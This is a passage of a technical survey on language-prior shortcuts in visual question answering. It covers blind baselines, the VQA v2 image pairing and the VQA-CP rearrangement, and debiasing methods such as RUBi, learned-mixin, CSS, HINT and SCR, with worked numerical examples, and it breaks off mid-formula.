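# Language-prior shortcuts in visual question answering, and whether their lessons hold for reasoning and embodied agents

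## What it means for a model to answer without using the image

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a written question about an image. In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) proposed the open-ended form of the task, published a dataset of about 760,000 questions, and reported that models which received only the question did surprisingly well. They explained that a question such as "What color is the banana?" has a likely answer, which a model can learn to give without the image. *Language bias in Visual Question Answering* (2021), a survey of later work, gives as its classic case a model that receives a photograph of an unripe green banana and still answers "yellow".

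Many models that take images now write out long reasoning before they answer, many learn by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and some steer robot arms or cars. Like earlier visual question answering models, they sometimes produce an answer or a movement that does not depend on the current image. Whether this is the same language-prior shortcut or a different failure that resembles it depends on what goes wrong in each case.

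### One hundred bananas

Suppose a test has 100 photographs of bananas, each with the question "What colour is the banana?" The banana is yellow in 80 of them and green or brown in the other 20. A program that prints "yellow" every time scores 80%. A model that receives the photographs and scores 90% has therefore gained only 10 points from vision, out of a possible 20.

The pull towards "yellow" is a *language prior*, a preference for the answer that the question's words alone make likely. The 80% is a *blind baseline*, the score of a model that answers without the image. Researchers obtain a blind baseline in two ways. They can train a new model on the questions and answers alone, which measures how well the dataset's questions predict their answers. *RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) puts this figure at about 44% for VQA v2, a widely used dataset. Researchers can also withhold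 the image from a trained model at test time, which measures how well that model can still answer. Withholding the image can understate the prior, because a model that declines to answer without an image scores zero but may still rely on the prior when given one.

*Visual grounding* is the dependence of an answer or action on the relevant content of the current image. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe networks that recognise cows on grass but fail when the cow stands on a beach. Such a network uses the image, but it relies on the grass instead of the cow. Geirhos and colleagues define a *shortcut* as a rule that works on test data resembling the training data but fails when the situation changes. A model that answers "yellow" from the words of a question about a banana's colour is also using a shortcut, this time through language.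 Cadene and colleagues explain why models learn this shortcut so readily. When most bananas in the training set are yellow, linking the words to the answer is much easier than finding the banana and judging its colour, and the few exceptions do little to correct the habit.

Two models can have the same overall score but differ in how often they are right when the answer is uncommon. Suppose a test asks for the color of 100 bananas, 80 of them yellow. Model A is right on all 80 yellow bananas and 10 of the other 20. Model B is right on 90% of each kind, or 72 yellow bananas and 18 others. Both score 90%. Suppose a new test has 20 yellow bananas and 80 others, and each model keeps its accuracy on each kind. A program that always prints "yellow" drops from 80% to 20%. Model A gets 20 plus 40 right, or 60%, while model B stays at 90%.

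The new test is an *out-of-distribution test*, meaning that its data deliberately differ in some way from the training data. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) argue in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* that the usual practice of using training and test sets with the same most common answers hides the problem, because a model that has memorised those answers does acceptably on both. *Debiasing* is any change to the training or the data meant to stop a model from relying on a language prior.

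### How the image gets in and the answer comes out

A *vision-language model* (VLM) is a language model that also takes images as input. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented as lists of numbers, so a VLM has to convert the image into the same form. In Qwen3-VL, a model family from Alibaba, one network turns the image into a grid of features and a smaller one merges each two-by-two block into a single token (Qwen Team, 2025, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*). The language model then receives these visual tokens together with the question.

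Under the formula in *VTCBench* (2025), an 896-by-896-pixel image has 56 by 56 patches and becomes 784 tokens, one for every four patches. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 cuts an image of the same size into 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 tokens. Some fine detail may be lost before the tokens reach the language model.

*Attention* moves information between tokens. For each token, the network computes a weight for every token it has access to, then mixes in their contents in proportion to those weights. The introductory book *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes this as the usual way for a language model to draw on the visual tokens. A large weight on the banana's patches shows that information could flow from them, but not that it determined the answer.

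The model then writes its output one token at a time. The probability of each new token is P(next token | image, question, text written so far). A *chain of thought* is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer or action, and it works because later tokens can build on earlier ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook from Leiden University, credits the method's popularity to an early result in which prompt examples with worked steps raised a language model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 16% to 47%.

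In *supervised fine-tuning*, an already trained model learns to imitate example outputs token by token. In *reinforcement learning*, the model generates its own outputs, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that earned high rewards. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* uses outputs whose final answer a program can check. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common algorithm for it, scores each sampled output against others for the same prompt.

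In its plain form, neither kind of training checks how the model reached its answer. On the hundred bananas, always answering "yellow" matches 80 of the example answers in one kind of training and earns the reward 80 times in the other. The remaining 20 encourage the model to use the picture, but how strongly depends on how many there are and whether an easier cue would also get them right.

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction into actions for a robot or vehicle. Developers start from a pretrained vision-language model and train it on recorded robot movements, as *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) explains. The model repeatedly takes in new images and outputs a short stretch of movement.

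### Where an output comes from if not from the image

The first candidate is the *answer frequencies in the training set*. In the 2017 paper, Agrawal and colleagues report that models typically show this by overwhelmingly answering "2" to questions that begin "how many" and "white" to those that begin "what color is". A model trained on a different dataset would have learned different favourites.

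*General knowledge from pretraining*, the broad first phase of training on very large collections of text and images, is harder to trace to any particular dataset. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) gives the example of a black swan, which anyone relying on what swans usually look like would call white. A model could make this mistake even if its question set contained no swans, so balancing the answers in that set may not remove the habit.

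Prior knowledge is not a fault in itself, and some questions call for it. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, asked five models what colour an object such as a strawberry *usually* is. With an ordinary photograph, every model was right more than 91% of the time. With a recoloured one, such as a blue strawberry, accuracy fell to between 17.7% and 55.7%, because the models tended to report the colour in the picture. It is therefore a mistake to assume that language always overrides the image.

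A model can also draw on *its own earlier reasoning text* instead of the image. If it writes "the banana is yellow" in its second sentence, it can take the colour from that sentence twenty sentences later without drawing on the image tokens again. This is harmless when the sentence was a correct reading of the photograph, since the text then carries visual information forward. But when the sentence came from a prior, everything after it inherits the mistake. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes how errors accumulate over a chain of steps. If each step independently had a 95% chance of being right, ten steps in a row would all be right about 60% of the time. *Visual forgetting* is the more specific proposal that a model relies less on the image as its chain of thought grows longer.

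Robots can also rely on *remembered motions and locations*. If the bottle stood in the same spot in every training demonstration, a policy (the trained model that controls the robot) can learn that spot instead of how to find the bottle. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms. In an *instruction shortcut*, the policy goes to where the named object was during training, even if the object has moved. In a *scene shortcut*, the policy recognises a familiar scene and performs the task it learned there, regardless of the new instruction. A scene shortcut does depend on the camera, so it is closer to the cow-and-grass example than to the banana example.

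Frequencies, general knowledge and remembered places are all stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model writes reasoning text while it answers, so an experimenter can read, edit or delete that text and see whether the answer changes. This is much harder to do with a fact stored across billions of parameters.

### Three claims that sound alike

"A model can pass this test without the image" is a claim about the test, and it doesn't imply that the model ignores images when it has them. In the 2015 study by Agrawal and colleagues, people answered 40.81% of the questions correctly without the pictures, but they used the pictures when they had them and got 83.30% right.

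Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, point out that an ordinary accuracy score doesn't distinguish reading the image from already knowing the answer. They tested six open-weight models with and without the images. On the standard questions in their collection, accuracy was 40–69% with the image and 5–9% without it. This is good evidence that the questions need the image, but it doesn't explain why the models still got 31–60% of them wrong when they had it.

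A blind score cannot establish that a model ignores an image it has. A model that correctly reads the colour of 80 yellow bananas gives the same 80 answers as one that says "yellow" without receiving the images. The direct test is to keep the question fixed and change the picture so that the right answer changes. If the output stays the same, either something other than the relevant part of the picture is producing it, or the model did not detect the change.

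A model may instead perceive the image wrongly, which can look the same from outside as not using it. Either could explain why a model answers "yellow" when shown a blue banana. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, tried to tell the two apart in ten models, using 493 pictures of recoloured objects. They fitted simple classifiers to the models' internal states in early layers. The classifiers recovered the colour about as well when the model went on to answer wrongly as when it answered correctly.

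A classifier might find information that plays no part in the model's answer, so they also changed internal states directly. In nine of the models, they copied states from a run on the ordinary picture into a run on the recoloured one, and 60% to 84% of the answers switched from the colour in the recoloured picture to the usual colour. They conclude that such errors often arise from how the model uses information it has taken in. This is persuasive for colour, which tends to cover a whole object and can be detected even with a coarse grid of tokens. The result could well be different for small print or a crowded shelf.

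In robotics, Zhang and colleagues likewise distinguish whether a policy can locate the named object in the camera image from whether that information guides the arm. Confusing the two can lead to the wrong remedy. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) observes that most remedies, such as a new image encoder or cropping and zooming, assume that the model cannot yet use the visual evidence. If the model already has that evidence but a prior outweighs it, a sharper image may not help much.

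### What would count as worse, better or different in kind

Reasoning or reinforcement learning worsens the old failure if it makes a model less sensitive to the image, and lessens it if it makes the model more sensitive. In the banana example, sensitivity is the percentage of yellow bananas for which a model answers "yellow", minus the percentage of other bananas for which it gives that answer. The program that always prints "yellow" scores 100 minus 100, or zero. If every wrong answer on the other bananas is "yellow", model A scores 100 minus 50, or 50 points, and model B scores 90 minus 10, or 80, although their accuracy on the original test was the same.

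A rise in accuracy after further training is weak evidence by itself that a model has become better at using images. The model may get better at the arithmetic in a question about a chart while reading the chart no better than before. The gap between scores with and without the image is also ambiguous. Suppose a model scores 90% with images and 60% without, and after further training scores 90% and 80%. The gap has shrunk from 30 points to 10. The model may have stopped using some of the images, or it may use them as before and have become better at guessing without them. Only a test that changes the image while keeping the question fixed, run before and after the training, can distinguish these explanations.

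A newer model's failure differs in kind from the language-prior shortcut if its output comes from a different source or if fixing it takes a different remedy. Experiments can test both. To find the source, researchers can change "yellow" to "green" in the model's reasoning text, leave the photograph alone, and see whether the final answer follows the text or the photograph. With a robot, they can move the bottle and see whether the arm follows it. To test the remedy, they can even out the answer frequencies in the training data. If that restores sensitivity to the image, the failure is the same shortcut in a newer model. The failure is a different one if sensitivity returns only after a change to what the model writes before answering, or to where objects stand in the robot's demonstrations.

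A different kind of shortcut could be either worse or better. Compared with its predecessor, a reasoning model could depend more on the image in its first few sentences and less by the time it answers. A single score for the final answer would not show either difference.

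## The VQA dataset: how language priors were found and the images balanced

One early measurement came from DAQUAR, a dataset of 12,468 questions and answers about photographs of indoor scenes. In *Ask Your Neurons*, Malinowski, Rohrbach and Fritz (2015) trained one version of a neural network with the photographs and another without them. The first scored 19.43% and the second 17.15%, so the photographs added just over two points. On a reduced version of the test, with 297 questions, the best scores were 34.68% with images and 32.32% without. One variant of the model scored three points lower on this smaller test with images than without them, a difference of only about nine questions.

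People who saw the photographs got 50.20% right. Malinowski and colleagues report 7.86% in their text and 7.34% in their table for people who didn't see them. The table also lists 7.86% as the score of an earlier system, so the figure in the text may be a copying error. The blind network scored more than twice as high as people without the photographs, whichever figure is correct.

Some very crude programs help to explain how. In a longer version of the paper, also called *Ask Your Neurons* (2016), a program that gives DAQUAR's most common answer, "2", to every question scores 4.97%. One that gives the most common answer for each type of question, such as colour or counting, scores 11.35%. A look-up table that stores the most common training answer to each exact question scores 15.44%, even though it cannot answer new questions. The table has no common sense, yet it comes within two percentage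 points of the blind network. Malinowski and colleagues saw a form of common sense in the network's guesses, and some guesses fit that description (cabinets are usually brown). But when the network wrongly answered "6" to "How many burner knobs are there?", its training data, which a person guessing without the photograph would not have seen, contained exactly that question about another kitchen, with "6" as the only answer.

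### What the question alone was worth

DAQUAR was small and every score on it was low. The original VQA dataset, now usually called VQA v1, has 614,163 questions about 204,721 photographs, plus a smaller set of questions about clip-art scenes. Ten people answered each question. An answer's accuracy is min(n/3, 1), where n is the number of people who gave it, so an answer that two people gave scores 2/3. If six people say "yes" and four say "no", both answers score 1.

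In their 2015 paper, Agrawal and colleagues compared models that received different parts of the input. These are their scores on the photographs, in per cent:

| What the program uses | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always "yes") | 29.66 | 70.81 | 0.39 | 1.15 |
| Image only | 28.13 | 64.01 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| Question type only (most common answer) | 37.54 | 71.03 | 35.77 | 9.38 |
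| Question only | 50.39 | 78.41 | 34.68 | 30.03 |
| Question and image | 57.75 | 80.50 | 36.77 | 43.08 |

Adding the image raised accuracy by about seven points overall, but by only two on yes/no questions and two on number questions. The longer version of *Ask Your Neurons* reports a similar gap for its own networks on this dataset, with 48.86% accuracy without the image and 55.52% with it, so the result was not limited to one design.

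A breakdown by the question's opening words, which Agrawal and colleagues ran with a simpler network, is more informative:

| Question begins | Question only | Question and image | People with the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sport | 37.96 | 81.12 | 95.59 |
| What animal | 23.12 | 59.70 | 92.51 |
| What color | 33.37 | 43.53 | 86.06 |
| Is there | 86.50 | 86.37 | 96.43 |
| Is the | 70.76 | 69.87 | 95.67 |
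| How many | 43.78 | 40.33 | 86.32 |

Adding the image more than doubled the score on sports and animals but slightly lowered it on counting. These networks received the whole photograph as a single list of numbers, which can indicate a tennis court but probably holds little information about whether there are three chairs or four. The lack of improvement on counting is therefore evidence of both weak vision and a strong prior, which are hard to separate. If the image features contain no usable count, the best a model can do is default to "2".

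*Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models* (Agrawal, Batra and Parikh, 2016) tested how often a model's answer to a question stayed the same when the image changed. It used 263 questions that each occurred with at least 25 different images. For 56% of these questions, a standard network gave the same answer for at least half the images. Two newer models that apply attention to regions of the image did so for 42% and 40% of the questions. The paper also tested shortened questions. Given only the first half of the words, the standard network gave the same answer as it did to the full question in 40% of cases.

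Repeating an answer is not always a mistake, since the right answer may be the same for many of the images. The standard network's accuracy was 56% on questions where it gave the same answer for just over half the images, slightly above its overall 54%, so repeating answers did not lower its accuracy under the dataset's own scoring.

### How the questions gave away their answers

The instructions for writing VQA v1's questions were meant to prevent this. Paid online workers were asked to write questions that would stump a "smart robot" and that nobody could answer without the image. A worker could follow those instructions and still contribute to the prior, because the pattern appears only across thousands of questions.

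The workers could see the picture as they wrote their questions, and this influenced what they asked. Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015), in *Yin and Yang*, found the effect in the clip-art half of the dataset. All 22 test questions beginning "Are there leaves on" were about trees, and answering "no" to every one scored 98%. Many of the scenes had trees in full leaf, but people didn't think to ask about leaves they could plainly see. Someone who guessed "yes" because trees usually have leaves would therefore be wrong nearly every time.

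Questions about objects are usually biased toward "yes", because people ask about what they have noticed. Suppose 20 photographs out of 1,000 contain a clock tower. If someone asked "Is there a clock tower in the picture?" about all 1,000, "no" would be right 98% of the time. But if only people who have spotted a tower ask, "yes" is nearly always right. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that in VQA v1, the answer to questions beginning "Is there a clock" was "yes" 98% of the time. It also reports the dataset's best-known figure, that answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a", without using the rest of the question or the image, scores 87%.

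This selection effect probably explains much of the gap between question-only models and people who answered without seeing the photographs. Those people scored 67.60% on yes/no questions, about eleven points below the question-only network, which, unlike them, had trained on what question writers tend to ask.

Other priors seem to come from the images themselves. "Tennis" is the answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", presumably in part because of which photographs were collected. In the clip-art scenes, the answer to "Is it raining?" is always "no" because the clip-art library contains no rain.

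### Pairing each question with a second image

Answers have to be balanced question by question, because the aim is to make the answer less predictable given the question, P(A | Q). Goyal and colleagues explain why balancing answers only across the whole dataset fails. The dataset could hold equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers while "Is there a clock" still predicted "yes" and "Is the man standing" still predicted "no".

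Zhang and colleagues had already done this for yes/no questions about clip art, where workers could simply drag the sun out from behind a cloud to reverse an answer. Nobody could edit photographs so easily in 2016, so Goyal and colleagues searched for existing ones:

1. They took a question, its photograph and its answer from VQA v1.
2. They found the 24 most similar photographs in the collection, using the internal features of an image-recognition network.
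3. A worker picked one for which the question still made sense but the answer was different. "What is the woman doing?" needs a picture with a woman in it.
4. Ten other workers answered the question for the new photograph, and their most common response became its answer.

The result was VQA v2, with about 1.1 million pairs of question and image, nearly twice as many as before.

In VQA v1, questions with the same opening as "Is the man standing?" had the answer "no" 69% of the time. Suppose the original photograph shows a man sitting on a bench, and the worker picks a similar one in which the man is standing. A question-only model computes P(answer | question), so it gives the same output for both photographs. The correct answer is "no" for the first and "yes" for the second, so the model can get at most one right, however it was trained. On a test made up entirely of such pairs, its accuracy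 could not exceed 50%.

A model that receives the image can answer correctly for both images in a balanced pair, but it may not. With a 69% prior for "no", the odds of "no" are about 2.2 to 1 before the model considers the image. An ideal reasoner would switch to "yes" only if the photograph favoured "yes" by more than that, so it would still answer "no" if the man were blurry or half-hidden. Balanced pairs are therefore useful in training as well as in testing, because training on them starts the odds at 1 to 1, so even weak visual evidence can decide the answer.

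### How far scores fell, and how much came back

Goyal and colleagues trained four models on the old data and on the new. The first receives only the question, and the second is the same design with the image added. HieCoAtt and MCB use attention, and MCB had won the 2016 VQA Challenge. Because the balanced training set was so much larger, they also trained on a portion of it about the size of the original. Scores are in per cent:

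| Trained on | Tested on | Question only | Question and image | HieCoAtt | MCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | v1 | 48.21 | 54.40 | 57.09 | 60.36 |
| v1 | Balanced | 41.40 | 47.56 | 50.31 | 54.22 |
| Balanced, same size as v1 | Balanced | 41.47 | 49.23 | 51.88 | 56.08 |
| Balanced, full set | Balanced | 43.01 | 51.62 | 54.57 | 59.14 |

The three models that use images lost between six and seven points on the balanced test, about as much as the model that doesn't. Accuracy fell most on yes/no questions, where MCB dropped from 81.20% to 70.40%. Goyal and colleagues conclude that the models had been exploiting the priors. Some of the drop may instead have occurred because the new photographs were chosen to resemble the old ones, which makes them harder for the vision system to tell apart.

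Retraining on the same amount of balanced data recovered between a quarter and a third of the loss for the image models, and almost nothing for the question-only model. This modest recovery is the fairest measure of what balancing achieved. Training on the full balanced set brought MCB back to within about a point of its old score, but that gain reflects both the balancing and the larger amount of data. On "other" questions, MCB's gain seems to have come entirely from the extra data. Its score fell from 47.90% to 47.43% with the same-size set and rose to 51.23% with the full one.

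The pairs also show directly whether a model's answer changes with the picture, because they were built so that the same answer would rarely be right for both photographs. Trained on the old data, HieCoAtt gave the same answer to both photographs in 59.9% of pairs and got both right in 13.5%. Training on balanced data made it more sensitive to the image, but it still gave the same answer in 49.4% of pairs and got both right in 17.7%.

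### What the pairs left in place

Balancing spread the answers to each type of question more evenly, raising their entropy by 56% on average. But the question-only model still scored 67.01% on yes/no questions in the VQA v2 test. It would have been limited to 50% if each of these questions had been paired with one image for which every annotator answered yes and another for which every annotator answered no.

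Part of the excess comes from the scoring rule, which can give full marks to both "yes" and "no" when people disagree. Zhang and colleagues had seen this in their clip-art pairs, where a blind model scored above 60% on single scenes but zero when it had to get both scenes of a pair right. Another part comes from failed pairings, since in about 9% of cases the ten new workers settled on the same answer as before. The largest gap in the balancing is the 22% of questions for which workers found no suitable photograph among the 24. This often happened when the required answer was rare, and Goyal and colleagues give the example of a banana that is not yellow. Those questions stayed in the dataset without a second image, so balancing tended to miss some of the strongest priors.

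In *Quantifying and Alleviating the Language Prior Problem in Visual Question Answering*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2019) measured how much of the language prior remained after the images were balanced. In the training data, "2" was the answer to 31% of "how many" questions in VQA v1 and 27% in VQA v2. They also found that newer models' wrong answers to "how many" and "what color" questions in VQA v2 clustered on the answers that were most common in training. Guo and colleagues argue that without a prior the errors would be spread much more evenly. That seems too strong for counting, because a model that uses the image but miscounts three dogs will often say "2". The clustering is therefore consistent with a language prior but doesn't establish that there is one.

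Their *language prior score* has a similar weakness. It computes (1 − P) × σ(s) for each answer to each type of question, then averages the results. P is the fraction of the model's uses of that answer that are correct, s is the answer's share of the training data, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. For "2" in VQA v2, s is 0.27 and σ(s) is about 0.57, while for an answer that hardly ever occurs, σ(s) is 0.50. Frequency therefore changes the score very little, and the score is mostly an error rate. On "how many" questions in VQA v2, it was 49.80 for a question-only model and 46.30 for Counter, a model with a counting module. On "what animal" questions, the same two models scored 53.55 and 31.09. This repeats the pattern of 2015, when images helped with animals but not with counting, and it is again unclear whether the errors came from language priors or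 poor visual recognition.

Pairing also does not prevent shortcuts that depend partly on the image. Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, searched the VQA v2 training set for simple rules that predict an answer from words in the question, objects in the picture, or both. One rule uses words alone and predicts "white" if the question contains "what", "color", "is" and "snow". It was right for about 96% of the matching questions in the validation set, but wrong for a question about a pink snow suit. Another rule predicts "tennis" if the question contains "what" and "sport" and the picture contains a racket. It was right 99% of the time, but failed on a photograph containing a racket when the question was about the soccer field in the background.

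Dancette and colleagues found about 1.12 million such rules, and roughly 90% combined words with objects. Adding a second photograph doesn't discourage models from using the racket rule and may even strengthen it. If a tennis picture is paired with a baseball picture, a model can get both right by detecting the racket and the bat, without working out which part of the scene the question is about. The existence of a rule doesn't prove that any model uses it, so they also tested models on examples where the rules give the wrong answer. Accuracy fell sharply, and the predictions of several rules closely tracked the models' predictions.

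*Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (2022) sorts these cues into nine kinds, based on the question's type, its keywords, the objects in the image, and combinations of these. VQA-CP, a widely used rearrangement of the VQA data meant to expose language priors, changes only the link between question type and answer.

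## VQA-CP: training methods against language priors, and why many of their gains did not hold

Even with its paired photographs, VQA v2 has the same common answers in training and test, so memorising them still raises a model's score. In 2017, Agrawal and colleagues kept the existing questions, photographs and answers but changed which of them a model trains on. They called the result VQA-CP, for "changing priors". Its versions 1 and 2 rearrange VQA v1 and v2 respectively.

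VQA-CP groups questions that have the same opening words and the same answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" belong together if the dog and the plate are both white, while a question about a black dog belongs to another group. Each group goes whole into either the training set or the test set. The training groups were chosen to cover as many of the test set's words as possible, so that few of those words would be new to a model. VQA-CP v2 has about 438,000 training questions and 220,000 test questions. The most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in the training set and "baseball" in the test set.

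The effect is more extreme on yes/no questions because there are only two answers to separate. If the "Is there a" questions answered "no" go into training, those left for the test are answered "yes". This happened in VQA-CP v1, and every model's accuracy on these questions fell by about 70%.

### How far the models fell

Agrawal and colleagues trained and tested each model on the ordinary data and then again on the rearranged data. These are some of their results for version 2, in per cent:

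| Model | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 | Yes/no, VQA v2 | Yes/no, VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for the question type | 32.06 | 8.76 | 64.42 | 19.36 |
| Question only | 43.01 | 15.95 | 67.95 | 35.09 |
| Question and image | 51.61 | 19.73 | 73.06 | 34.25 |
| SAN | 52.02 | 24.96 | 68.89 | 38.35 |
| MCB | 59.71 | 36.33 | 77.91 | 41.01 |

SAN (stacked attention network), which uses the question to pick out parts of the image in two passes, lost 27 points, and MCB lost 23. On questions that are neither yes/no nor counting, MCB fell much less, from 51.76% to 40.57%.

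The yes/no scores are the most telling evidence that the models had learned the answer frequencies. A coin toss would get about half of these questions right, and so would a model with poor vision and no other cue, so a score of 41% means that something steered the model towards the wrong answer. Later criticism of VQA-CP does not weaken this evidence.

The size of the drop in accuracy is harder to interpret. If every training question that begins "Is there a" has the answer "no", the model has to learn when to answer "yes" from questions with other wordings. Some of the drop may therefore reflect a failure to transfer what the model learned, which could happen even in a model that uses the image.

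### Limiting what the question can contribute

Agrawal and colleagues also built GVQA (Grounded Visual Question Answering), a model that separates recognising what is in an image from identifying plausible answers. For "What color is the dog?", one part receives the image and only the word "dog" from the question. It finds the dog and lists concepts such as "black" and "furry". Another part receives the whole question but no image, and predicts only which of 50 answer clusters, such as colours, contains the answer. A final part combines the two results and outputs "black". For a yes/no question such as "Is the person wearing shorts?", the model extracts "shorts" and checks whether the image part has recognised any.

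GVQA, which builds on SAN, raised the VQA-CP v2 score from SAN's 24.96% to 31.30%, but scored almost four points lower than SAN on ordinary VQA v2. Nearly all of the gain came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose by about 20 points. On questions outside the yes/no and counting categories, accuracy rose by only 0.4 points.

A design like this is hard to add to an existing model. Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee (2018), in *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, change the training instead. A VQA model converts the question into a list of numbers, its *encoding*, before combining it with the image. They attach a second, small network that tries to predict the answer from this encoding alone. The main model then trains on

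L = L(VQA) − λ × L(question only)

Each L on the right is a loss, a number that is large when the predictions are bad. Because of the minus sign, the main model's overall loss falls when the small network's predictions get worse, so training removes from the encoding the information that lets the small network predict the answer. Meanwhile, the small network keeps adapting to whatever information is left. The constant λ sets the strength of this effect. If λ is too large, the encoding loses even the information that "What color" asks for a colour.

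Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore add a second term, which rewards a large value of

H(answer | question) − H(answer | question, image)

H is entropy, which is high when a prediction spreads over many answers and low when it concentrates on one. The term allows "blue" to be the likely colour of the sky before the model uses the image, as long as the image then makes the prediction more certain, even if it doesn't make it more correct.

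With both terms, SAN's accuracy on VQA-CP v2 rose from 24.96% to 33.29%. The stronger UpDn, which detects objects and then uses the question to weight them, rose only from 39.74% to 41.17%. Its yes/no accuracy rose by 23 points, but its accuracy on "other" questions, those outside the yes/no and counting categories, fell by more than 10 points.

### Question-only branches, with a worked example

Another group of methods leaves the question encoding alone and changes how much the model learns from each example. RUBi, by Cadene and colleagues, adds a question-only branch during training. The branch outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each answer, and RUBi multiplies the main model's scores by these numbers before computing the loss:

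new scores = scores(image, question) × σ(branch(question))

In their illustration, the branch favours "yellow" for a question about a banana. If the banana is yellow, the main model's loss falls from 0.22 to 0.06, so the model learns little from that example. If the banana is green, the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20 because the probability of "green" drops from 0.5 to 0.3. Exceptions to the prior therefore have more influence on training. The researchers discard the branch before testing.

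Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, start from a simpler version of the same idea. They train a question-only model first, freeze it, and then train the main model as its partner. In the *bias product*, the joint probability of each answer is

p̂(answer) ∝ p(answer) × b(answer)

where p comes from the main model, b comes from the question-only model, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

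Suppose 80 of 100 plates in the training photographs are white and 20 are black. For the question "What color is the plate?", the question-only model gives "white" a probability of 0.8 and "black" 0.2, while the main model gives each 0.5. Multiplying the two models' probabilities gives 0.40 for "white" and 0.10 for "black", which normalize to 0.8 and 0.2. If the plate in the photograph is black, the joint loss is −ln 0.2, or 1.61, compared with 0.69 for the main model alone. If the plate is white, the joint loss is only 0.22.

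For the joint probability of "black" to reach 0.9, the main model must give "black" a probability of about 0.97. The question-only model's odds are 4 to 1 for "white", and the joint odds must be 9 to 1 for "black", so the main model needs odds of 36 to 1. For a white plate, the main model needs to give "white" only 0.69 to reach the same joint confidence.

Training also pushes the main model towards the right answer in proportion to 1 − p̂. While the main model gives both answers equal probability, each black plate adds a push of 0.8 towards "black" and each white plate adds 0.2 towards "white". The 20 black plates add 16 in total and so do the 80 white ones, so the pushes cancel. The words alone therefore don't push the main model towards "white", and it can lower its loss further only by using differences between the photographs. In ordinary training the totals would be 10 for "black" and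 40 for "white".

On VQA-CP v2 this neat scheme barely helped. The bias product scored 39.93%, against 39.18% with no debiasing. Clark and colleagues suggest that its underlying assumption is often too strong, namely that once the answer is known, the question-based cue tells nothing further about the rest of the example. Their *learned-mixin* lets the main model decide how much to trust the question-only model each time:

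p̂(answer) ∝ p(answer) × b(answer)^g

Here g is a non-negative number that the network computes for each example. At g = 0 the question-only model has no influence, and at g = 1 the formula reduces to the bias product. This version scored 48.69%.

A model can set g to zero and learn the prior itself, which the method is meant to prevent. To discourage this, the *learned-mixin +H* variant adds a penalty when the question-only part of the formula is too evenly spread, which pushes g up. It scored 52.05%.

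The plate example shows a possible side effect. If g were 2 for every plate, the question-only part would favour "white" by 16 to 1. The true proportion is only 4 to 1, so training would push the main model to favour "black" by 4 to 1 whenever it could not make out the plate. Used alone after training, the main model would guess "black" for 80% of such plates. This reverses the prior, and would earn a high score on a test where black plates outnumber white ones. The exact figures do not carry over to Clark and colleagues' VQA version, which treats every possible answer as a separate two-way decision, but the direction of the effect does.

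### Hiding the evidence, and pointing to it

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing for Robust Visual Question Answering*, create new training examples by removing what the answer depends on. Their method, CSS, works on images as follows:

1. It selects the detected objects whose names are closest to the nouns in the question and answer, such as the tie for "What color is the man's tie?"
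2. It estimates how much each object contributes to the right answer, by computing how the answer's probability would change if the numbers that describe the object changed slightly.
3. It removes the objects with the largest contributions, up to a set share of the total.
4. It tests the model on the removed objects alone. If the model still gives the right answer, "green", CSS concludes that they contained the evidence, and labels the image without them "not green".

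In the other half of the cases, CSS masks the word "tie" in the question and leaves the image whole.

CSS raised the VQA-CP v2 score of plain UpDn by only about 1.5 points, but it raised the score of learned-mixin +H from 52.45% to 58.95%, a record at the time. Chen and colleagues also report that the objects with the most influence on the model became more relevant to the question. However, they judged relevance with the same word-similarity score they had used to select objects for removal, which favours their method.

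HINT and SCR go the opposite way and direct the model towards the evidence. Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, used records of which parts of a blurred photograph people chose to sharpen in order to answer a question. The records cover about 6% of the VQA data. Training a model's attention to match them did not reduce language bias in their experiments, because the later layers could still disregard what the attention had picked out. HINT therefore works on *sensitivity*, the effect that a small change to an image region would have on the score of the correct answer. For every pair of regions that the model ranks differently from people, it adds the difference in sensitivity to the loss:

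L = Σ |sensitivity(r′) − sensitivity(r)| + λ × L(VQA)

where people found r more important than r′ but the model's sensitivities rank them the other way.

Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, noticed that a model can be sensitive to the right region and still answer wrongly. Their example is a man eating a banana. The banana's region supports the answer "banana", but the model says "hot dog", which is more frequent in training. Their method, SCR, first strengthens the link between the correct answer and at least one relevant object. It then takes up to five wrong answers that the model ranks above the correct one and adds

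Σ w(a) × [sensitivity of a − sensitivity of the correct answer]

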